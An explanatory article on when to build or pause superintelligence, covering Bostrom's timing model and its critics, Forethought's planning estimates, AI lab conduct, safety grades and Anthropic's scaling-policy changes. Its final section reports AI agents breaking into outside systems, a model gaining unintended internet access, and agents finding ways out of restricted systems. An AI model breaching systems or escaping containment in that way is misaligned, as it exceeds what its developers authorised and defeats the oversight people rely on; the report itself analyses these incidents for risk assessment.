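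A higher initial risk makes some delay worthwhile. If the initial risk is 50%, the best wait is about 9 years when the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. The best wait is about 4 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, because the safety work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best not to wait, because people die faster than safety improves. Bostrom adds that people who value the near future more should usually wait longer, as should people who would not risk their present life for a chance of a very long one. If superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, the best launch date is sooner. Old or seriously ill people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people, and giving extra weight to the worst off also brings the best date forward.

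He advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to be most productive once researchers have the system to study. For weeks or months, they could test it in controlled conditions and use its own abilities to help make it safe. Progress might stay fast for about another year, then slow down as they ran out of easier problems. In most of the cases he calculates, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, speeding up development beforehand is also worthwhile, because researchers would reach the productive period sooner.

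Testing during the pause would help developers decide when to end it. Bostrom imagines a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its true risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 95% risk would almost always fail, but a single pass would hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because those systems would pass 90% and 80% of the time. He therefore recommends launching after repeated passes and waiting after failures, instead of setting a fixed date. This works only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch after a failed test.

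Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or to the military if governments exempted national security. Enforcement could require a dangerously powerful state, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months, much shorter than some of the pauses his model favours. One reader thought most of Bostrom's objections were to weak versions of the proposal, and that the danger of pausing too early might have applied in 2023 but probably no longer did in 2026.

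### Replies to Bostrom

Most of the objections concern what the calculation leaves out. On LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that besides long and pleasant lives, people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which might be part of a better one, and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch.

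Another reader compared ignoring future generations to the outlook of a sociopath. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so his assumption describes their behaviour better than complete impartiality would. The reader agreed that people care less about future generations, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

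Even a little concern for future generations changes the result a lot. One commenter modified the model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, this moves the best launch date from about 9 years away to about 22, and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, on a view that counts everyone who might ever live, very long delays could be justified if they reduced existential risk.

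Another commenter asked readers to imagine killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's first calculation treats this as equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long, because each person's life expectancy is the same in both cases. Most people would find the mass killing monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could continue civilisation. The example shows why a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch, though it doesn't refute a calculation that only compares life expectancies.

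In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody would have asked the people at risk for their consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a complete ban, which even he finds excessive, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He also worries that AI executives will use Bostrom's paper to justify racing ahead, although Bostrom says it doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

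Some readers rejected the assumption that death is the worst outcome. If a few people controlled an obedient superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. One reply was that owners would have no economic use for human servants once machines were better at everything. Others answered that people also enslave and humiliate one another to feel powerful. If such outcomes are likely, life expectancy is a poor measure of success, since a very long life could be worse than an early death.

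Others thought Bostrom had neglected ways of extending life without superintelligence, such as better medicine, or freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that either would make a longer wait more attractive, but said that longevity research has been slow and few people choose to be frozen. His paper does calculate the effect of lower death rates. For example, if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would die in less than 10 years at today's death rates. A critic replied that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so readers can't tell how much it should affect their plans.

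The best launch date hardly depends on how long people would live after superintelligence, once that life is very long, because a person's chance of reaching it matters much more. One commenter thought Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that assuming a million years instead would make immediate launch best in almost every case. In Bostrom's basic formula, the change shortens a wait of 8.8 years only to 8.2.

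The objection about future generations is the most important, because counting them can change the recommendation from "launch now" to "wait 46 years" even if the estimated danger of AGI stays the same. The case for pausing late is more robust than the case for moving fast. McAleese also expects alignment research to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, since researchers will know better what kind of system they need to make safe. But moving fast towards AGI in order to pause later is risky because the developers might not pause.

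### Which arrival dates to prepare for

Most people can't choose when AGI arrives, but they can choose which arrival dates to prepare for. The most likely date is not always the best choice, and neither is the most dangerous one. If AGI arriving next year would be very dangerous but a new charity could do nothing about it in time, the charity should plan for a later date. Forethought calls the good that a given effort would do if AGI arrived at a certain time its *leverage*. For work on preventing AI takeover,

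value of preparing for a date = probability of that date × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

The last factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictatorship or a war would ruin the future anyway. Two Forethought researchers estimated this value for scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and multiplied the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. One set of their estimates is shown below. Each chance assumes success in the rows above it.

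| Chance, if AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They avoid serious errors in working out and acting on those values | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Forethought gives the last product as 0.14, although its inputs multiply to 0.16. Either way, the future is most valuable in the 2035 scenario, 1.29 times as valuable as in the 2027 scenario. The other researcher's estimates are much lower, 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but their ratio is higher, at 1.54. If both scenarios were equally likely, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would do as much good as reducing it in 2027 by about 1.3 points on Forethought's estimates, or 1.5 points on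 the other researcher's.

Now suppose she thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely (40% against 20%), but she could reduce the risk by 3 points in 2027 and only 1 point in 2035. Counting the value of the 2027 future as 1, preparing for 2027 scores 0.6 (0.2 × 3). Preparing for 2035 scores 0.52 with the lower ratio (0.4 × 1 × 1.29) and 0.62 with the higher one, so her choice depends on which researcher's ratio she uses. Because the estimates are so rough, she should pay more attention to how much she could achieve in each scenario, where the differences between people are probably larger.

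Forethought suggests that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should concentrate on scenarios where AGI arrives soon, since few others could do their work at short notice. Donors may do more good by planning for about 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, but by 2035 there would have been time to train researchers and found organisations, and donors might be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers. Teaching school pupils about AI safety or supporting politicians early in their careers takes years to have an effect, so this work suits later dates, whereas detailed plans that use today's safety techniques are most useful if AGI is close.

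The calculation is different for people who want to improve the future in cases where AI does not take over, for example by preventing coups. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, so they should multiply the improvement they could make by the chance that it doesn't. If that chance is 60% for early AGI and 80% for late AGI, the same improvement is worth a third more if AGI arrives late. Forethought therefore tentatively recommends that they plan for AGI arriving in ten or more years.

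Ord argues for spreading effort over a broad range of possible arrival dates for AI. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Since he sees only a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, a book on the subject keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to arrive later. Long projects can also grow a great deal over time. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account.

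Ord still wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, because the world would be least ready then. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. But Ord thinks that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting later dates. Plans that depend on today's firms and politicians might no longer work by 2035, when AI may also have caused widespread unemployment.

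A commenter on Ord's essay accepted his broad range of dates but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought that preparations for early arrival usually remain useful if AGI comes late, while preparations for late arrival are less useful if it comes early. For example, a method for monitoring today's models might help with later ones, but a training programme that produces its first researchers in 2033 can't help if AGI arrives in 2028.

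The choice between two projects can depend on how useful short-term work would still be if AGI came late. Suppose a long-term project would do 12 units of good if AGI came late and 1 if it came early, while a short-term project would do 10 units if AGI came early. If the short-term project would do no good in the late case, it is the better choice only when the chance of early arrival is above about 57%. If it would still do 6 units of good in the late case, the chance only has to be above 40%. The commenter's argument is therefore strong for researchers whose results would last, but weaker for people trying to improve futures in which AI does not take over. He acknowledged that their work might have more leverage if AGI came later.

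Another commenter thought people relied too much on research, regardless of when AGI arrives. On this view, if AGI is close, research may not have time to solve problems such as the concentration of power, so more people should try to delay AGI instead. Their efforts would be valuable only if the delay reduced risk.

Preparing for early arrival can also do harm if AGI turns out to be further away. A reader objected that Anthropic and other companies reason that they should be at the forefront to make AGI safe because it may come soon, and then push the technology forward. If the short-term project did 2 units of harm in the late case, the chance of early arrival would have to be above 61% to justify it.

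## Whether a lab's conduct matters more if AGI is near

If AGI is three years away, the people who now run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will probably build it, and carelessness on their part could contribute to an existential catastrophe. If it is forty years away, most of them will have retired, and firms that don't exist yet may have taken over. Some people conclude that a lab's conduct deserves much more worry when AGI is near. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

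1. A lab's carelessness adds to existential risk only if the lab helps build AGI while its present leaders and habits are still in place.
2. That is likely only if AGI arrives soon.
3. As far as existential risk is concerned, worry about the lab's conduct should therefore rise and fall with the chance of early arrival.

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI's defenders might argue that global warming does more damage with every half degree, but "AI doesn't become dangerous until some specific point", so a company can build harmless chatbots now and start worrying later. OpenAI's charter, which Alexander quotes, relies on the same idea when it promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to AGI. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of when this would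 happen.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives some support to the first premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the size of the danger depends largely on what AI's developers and the societies that govern it decide to do. On this view, whether people lose control of a system depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A lab that has stopped competing to build these systems no longer makes those choices.

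As for the second premise, labs' habits can change quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If the order can change this much in about half a year, a company's grade in 2026 is weak evidence of how it will behave in 2045.

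### The argument as a product

The risk that a lab's conduct adds through early AGI is the product of three numbers:

added risk = p × q × d

A lab's conduct adds p × q × d percentage points to total risk, where p is the chance that AGI arrives early, q is the chance that the lab is among the builders if it does, and d is the number of points its conduct adds to the risk in that case. Suppose early arrival has a 10% chance, the lab has a 30% chance of being among the builders, and its carelessness would raise the risk from 20% to 30%. Its conduct then adds 0.1 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.3 points, to total risk. If early arrival has a 50% chance, it adds 1.5 points. Forecasts of early arrival made in 2026 range from well under 20% to over 50%, so two people who agree about how careless a lab is can still differ severalfold in how much it should worry them.

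The value of d depends on what the lab is compared with. If the risk is 30% with the lab as it is, 20% if it behaved well and 35% if a worse rival took its place, then its carelessness adds 10 percentage points, but closing it would add another 5. The comparison with good behaviour matters for deciding whether to criticise or regulate the lab, and the comparison with the rival for deciding whether it should exist at all. Amodei's defence of Anthropic relies on the comparison with a rival.

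A lab's good conduct can also spread to its rivals. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a careful lab lowers the risk from its rivals' systems as well as its own. This benefit grows with the chance that AGI arrives soon, so a higher chance is a reason to care more about a lab's merits as well as its faults.

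### Habits and laws that outlast the people who made them

One objection is that conduct today can affect AGI that arrives much later. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws could still apply in 2040, even if Anthropic no longer exists.

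The calculation therefore needs a second term for AGI that arrives later. Suppose present conduct would add an average of half a point to the risk from later AGI, partly through lasting habits inside the lab and partly through its influence on laws and other companies. If we keep the 30% and 10 points for early AGI, and assume a 20% chance in every case that AGI never arrives, the results are as follows.

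| Chance of early arrival | Chance of later arrival | Points added through early AGI | Points added through later AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.65 |

If the chance of AGI arriving early rises from 10% to 50%, the part of the lab's expected effect on risk that depends on early arrival grows fivefold, but the total effect grows only two and a half times. Someone who puts the chance of early arrival at just 1% still has reason to worry about the lab, almost entirely because of its lasting effects.

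A defender of the argument can reply that half a point is too much. A later generation has decades to repeal a bad law or abandon a bad habit, and written promises can be short-lived. Anthropic's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate lasted 29 months before the company dropped it in February 2026. But the policies and laws modelled on the original policy have so far lasted longer than that promise, so a lab's influence on others may outlast its own behaviour. Under this objection, worry still depends on timelines, but less.

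Bad precedents can spread in the same way. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By that summer, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. All four companies face the same competition, so the other three may not have been following Anthropic.

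### Labs that bring AGI closer

The product treats the chance of early arrival as a fact about the world that the lab can't change. Alexander replies to OpenAI's defenders that harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because the money and research that go into them speed up progress, leaving researchers less time to prepare for dangerous AI. He imagines environmentalists who expect to have solar power ready in 2045, until an oil company invents a fuel that will put every major city under water by 2031. The environmentalists would not be consoled if the company promised to behave well once the danger arrived.

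A lab can add more risk by making early AGI more likely than by engineering carelessly. Suppose its products raise the chance of early arrival from 10% to 12%, lowering the chance of later arrival by the same 2 points, and early AGI is 20 percentage points more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than later AGI. Total risk then rises by 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points, compared with 0.3 points from the lab's carelessness in the first example. The lab can have this effect even if it isn't among those that eventually build AGI.

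*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building their own successors with little or no human involvement. In *AISN #86*, a November 2026 newsletter, the non-profit Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of having advanced this process more aggressively than any other company by concentrating on AI that writes code. Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

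A lab can answer that its rivals would have made most of the same advances anyway. If they would have caused three quarters of the acceleration without it, the lab is responsible for only 0.1 of the 0.4 points. But every lab can say this about its rivals, and together they still bring AGI closer. Speeding up AGI adds to the risk only if early AGI is more dangerous than later AGI. Anyone who thinks it is has a reason to judge labs on how much they speed up the field, even while AGI seems distant.

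### Whether a 10% chance is already enough

Even if worry should scale with the chance that AGI arrives soon, a low chance may justify action. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that people should set their deadline for preventing a catastrophe by the date at which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived, instead of the usual 50%. A treaty ready by the median date has a 50% chance of coming too late, compared with 10% for one ready by the earlier date. In January 2026 he thought the 10% date fell that year, or possibly in 2027, and called for an immediate global pause. He compares the situation to astronomers seeing a 10% chance that aliens will land within the year.

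The amounts at stake partly support his view. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the 0.3 percentage points of risk that one careless lab adds at a 10% chance of early arrival equal about 24 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. At a 50% chance, the figure is 120 million. Most safety measures justified at the higher figure would also be justified at the lower one. The difference matters mainly for very expensive measures, such as stopping AI development everywhere.

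Replies to Colbourn focused on the 10% figure. Marcus Abramovitch put both the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom given AGI below 10%, which together imply a risk of less than 1% from AGI arriving that year. fergusq objected that the forecasts behind the figure were partly about passing a short list of tests, and that a company could train a single system on those tests without making it good at anything else. He added that the tests don't require the ability to improve AI, and suggested forecasting automated AI research directly. Colbourn had already said that the ability to do such research mattered most for existential risk, but that the world might pass the point of no return before anyone could settle a forecast about it.

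*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets an even lower threshold. It calls for urgent research and investment in precautions if there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive. This is a more modest demand than Colbourn's call for a global halt. Abramovitch's own position fits this version of the argument. He has fairly long timelines and a low P(doom), but still considers AI risk among the most important problems to work on.

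A threshold of 1% or 10% may be enough to decide whether to act, but how much to do still depends on the probability. Someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support outside audits of AI labs, while only the second may think a long and costly pause is worthwhile. Similarly, both might want a particular lab to improve, but only the second might refuse to work there.

### Harms that do not depend on AGI

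Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They see AI as a "normal technology" and expect it to change society much as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people still in control. On that view, a lab's conduct matters because of accidents, misuse, surveillance and unfairness, and would matter just as much if AGI never came.

The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies separate grades for current harms and existential safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

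| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers' concerns about current harms included the companies' growing military work. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. If the link exists, it is grave regardless of how soon AGI arrives.

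This objection doesn't defeat the argument from nearness, which is only about existential risk. One part of a person's judgement of a lab doesn't depend on when she expects AGI, while another grows with the chance that it arrives soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 could still condemn a lab strongly, but for different reasons than someone who expects it in 2029. A lab may also do better on one part than on the other. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, yet all three failed on existential safety, so a company's record on current harms is a poor substitute for evidence about how it would handle AGI.

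### What the low grades mean for risk

No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of highly capable AI. In the previous edition, from December 2025, none had scored above D, according to The Independent. The reviewers gave the companies some credit for researching how models work and monitoring the models' reasoning, but considered these efforts inadequate because "detection is not prevention".

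The grades can't be converted into percentage points of risk. They rest largely on what companies publish, and four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to modify, and that leaving safety to a handful of secretive firms is itself dangerous. Reviewers sceptical of catastrophic AI risk might have given higher grades, but they would still have had to explain how the companies plan to control AGI.

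If the reviewers are roughly right, the worst failings are common to the whole industry. The first example used a 30% chance that one particular lab would be among the builders. If every likely builder has the same fault, the chance that a builder will have it is nearly 100%. A fault that adds 10 percentage points to conditional risk then adds about one point to total risk, even if AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving early. A rule that bound every lab would therefore achieve more than replacing one lab with another, which would achieve little.

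### Holding companies to their own forecasts

Companies that expect AGI soon are also accused of racing to build a technology they say is dangerous. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which more than 1,000 people have signed. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the signatories include people who want AI to advance faster as well as people who want it to slow down.

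People with different timelines can agree that a lab is reckless if they judge it by its leaders' beliefs instead of their own. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AGI arriving soon may think a lab's carelessness adds 0.3 percentage points to total risk. If the lab's leaders put that chance at 50%, then by the same reasoning they should think it adds 1.5 points, and she can judge them by that figure. Similarly, a driver who believes his brakes are failing and keeps driving is reckless, even if a mechanic later finds nothing wrong.

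The best defence is that a company can fear AI and still have good reason to race to build it. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that having a careful company at the front makes everyone safer. Suppose the risk is 25% if the careful company takes part and 30% if it stays out. Taking part is then safer, even though both risks are high. But if its presence speeds up the race enough to raise the first figure to 32%, staying out is safer. Each side therefore needs to show how Anthropic's participation changes the overall risk, and critics can't make their case just by pointing out that the company fears AI while competing to build it.

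The evidence on Anthropic's behaviour is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares two lists of the company's actions. One, from the critic Nathan Calvin, includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. The other, from Amodei, includes delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, supporting export controls and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list involved large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. He concludes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

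Consistency between a company's warnings and its conduct is also a poor measure of safety. The Future of Life Institute criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down or dismissing the risks of the most advanced AI. There is therefore little inconsistency to accuse them of, but Mistral still came last in the index. If outsiders punish only the companies that admit the danger, they give the others a reason to keep quiet about it.

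### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a test of what happens to a lab's promises about future AI as that AI gets closer. Under the old policy, the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new version omits that commitment and separates the safety measures Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry.

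Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level. For example, models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon. By the time a longer laboratory study had finished, stronger models were available. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. Protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies.

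Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical of the change but became more positive. They point out that the old promise already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could force a costly pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they welcome the regular public risk reports that Anthropic added. But they argue that a company that blames competition should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

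Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead release a model whenever it can offer arguments it finds reasonable.

How much the change adds to risk depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise. Suppose a pause at the critical moment would cut the risk from Anthropic's AGI by 10 percentage points, and the change lowered the chance of such a pause from 20% to 10%. The change then adds one point to the risk from Anthropic's AGI. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of being among the builders, total risk rises by 0.03 points if the chance of early arrival is 10%, and by 0.15 points if it is 50%. The increase is small for Williams and Freund, who already thought a pause unlikely, and much larger for people who had believed the promise.

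Anthropic's record counts against waiting until AGI is near to judge a lab. The company made its strictest promise when the dangerous models were still several generations away, and withdrew it, in its words, "before we reach these higher levels". One of the remaining thresholds is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. At that threshold, Anthropic now promises to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap it calls non-binding. By late 2026, AI Futures calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Anyone who had put off scrutinising the company because it had promised to be careful later would have seen that promise weaken just as it was about to matter.

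If a promise depends on AGI being near, someone also has to decide when it is. Alexander raised this problem with OpenAI's charter in 2023, asking who would judge whether a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI, and what would count as AGI. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that even a company with full access to its models may be unable to tell when AGI is near.

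### Whether companies gain from talk of imminent AGI

A sceptic may suspect that the high probabilities of AGI arriving soon come from people who profit from them. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau's cynical suggestion that a company that simply calls itself exciting will not be believed, while one that says it is dangerous and might build superintelligence sounds both modest and exciting. Anthropic has also used the process its critics fear most to appeal to investors. When it applied to sell shares, it told them about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next, Mint reports.

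This is a good reason not to take a company's timeline at face value. If its leaders would say that AGI is near whether or not they believed it, their saying so is no evidence that it is. But outsiders can estimate the chance of early arrival from independent forecasts and measurements, and a commercial motive doesn't make a prediction false. Company leaders' recent forecasts of AI progress, for instance, were only slightly too optimistic.

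Warnings can also be expensive for the companies, because a company that exaggerates the danger to attract investors gives its opponents evidence to use in court. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the danger of losing control of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety, the groups quote leading figures at all five companies acknowledging the threat.

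Even if the suspicion is correct, the companies are still open to the charge of inconsistency. If their leaders believe AGI is near, the companies should act accordingly, and if they don't, they are misleading investors and the public. The leaders might be unsure, but even a 10% chance that AGI is near would call for a great deal of care.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing the training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety, Heath reported in August (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September a research model gained limited, unintended internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier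 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. While reviewing its agents' behaviour, the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during testing.

These incidents mainly affect estimates of conditional risk. They show that current systems sometimes act well outside what their developers have authorised, and that leading labs couldn't reliably contain them. Both make AGI built by these labs in the next few years look more dangerous, at least to anyone who had not expected such incidents.

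What Anthropic's incidents imply about other labs depends on whether poor security or the models' aims caused them. Anthropic told the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a setup error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from this claim, according to Mowshowitz. If the cause was a setup error, a more careful lab could have avoided it, so the incidents are evidence about Anthropic's conduct. If training had given the models a tendency to ignore limits, other labs that use similar methods probably have the same problem, and the incidents raise the estimated risk from all of them. Both causes could have contributed, since a secure system would have stopped a model that ignored its limits.

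The incidents matter less for timelines. Breaking into a well-defended system takes skill, so they are some evidence that AI is more capable than sceptics had thought. But forecasters who follow tests of programming ability had already seen most of that skill, so the incidents should change their forecasts less. The pauses hardly affect timelines, because they lasted days or weeks and the forecasts span years.

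OpenAI's pauses are moderately encouraging evidence about its conduct. The company stopped work twice, barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found several, which the company fixed. But the September incident happened after OpenAI had paused once to improve its safeguards. After training restarted, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

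Anthropic's pause is a different kind of evidence because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

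A pause after a public embarrassment is weaker evidence that a lab is careful than an unforced pause. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. After a serious incident, a careful lab would pause 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, since even a careless lab has customers and regulators to calm. A pause should then raise the observer's confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to 60%. If no incident has occurred, a careful lab might pause 30% of the time and a careless one 5%, so a pause should raise her confidence from 50% to 86%.

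The 5% chance that a careless lab announces a pause assumes that pausing is costly. Amodei said that the delays were costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That is a gain of roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion, though other news may have contributed. If investors reward a short pause, a careless lab might announce one 15% of the time, and the observer's confidence should rise only to 67%.

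Six weeks is a substantial delay in the race. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But it is a short time for safety research. If research lowers the risk from AGI by 5% a year, six weeks would reduce a 20% risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. Most of the benefit would have to come from the staff who have moved permanently and from better security.

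Neither company was bound by a promise to pause when it did so. Anthropic had dropped its commitment nine months earlier, although in April it stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Giving up a promise to pause is therefore weaker evidence of future recklessness than it seemed in February. But the old promise was meant for a harder case, in which a lab must stop for as long as its safeguards are inadequate, even while rivals overtake it. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If an extension lost the company its lead, that would be much stronger evidence about its conduct than the first six weeks have been.
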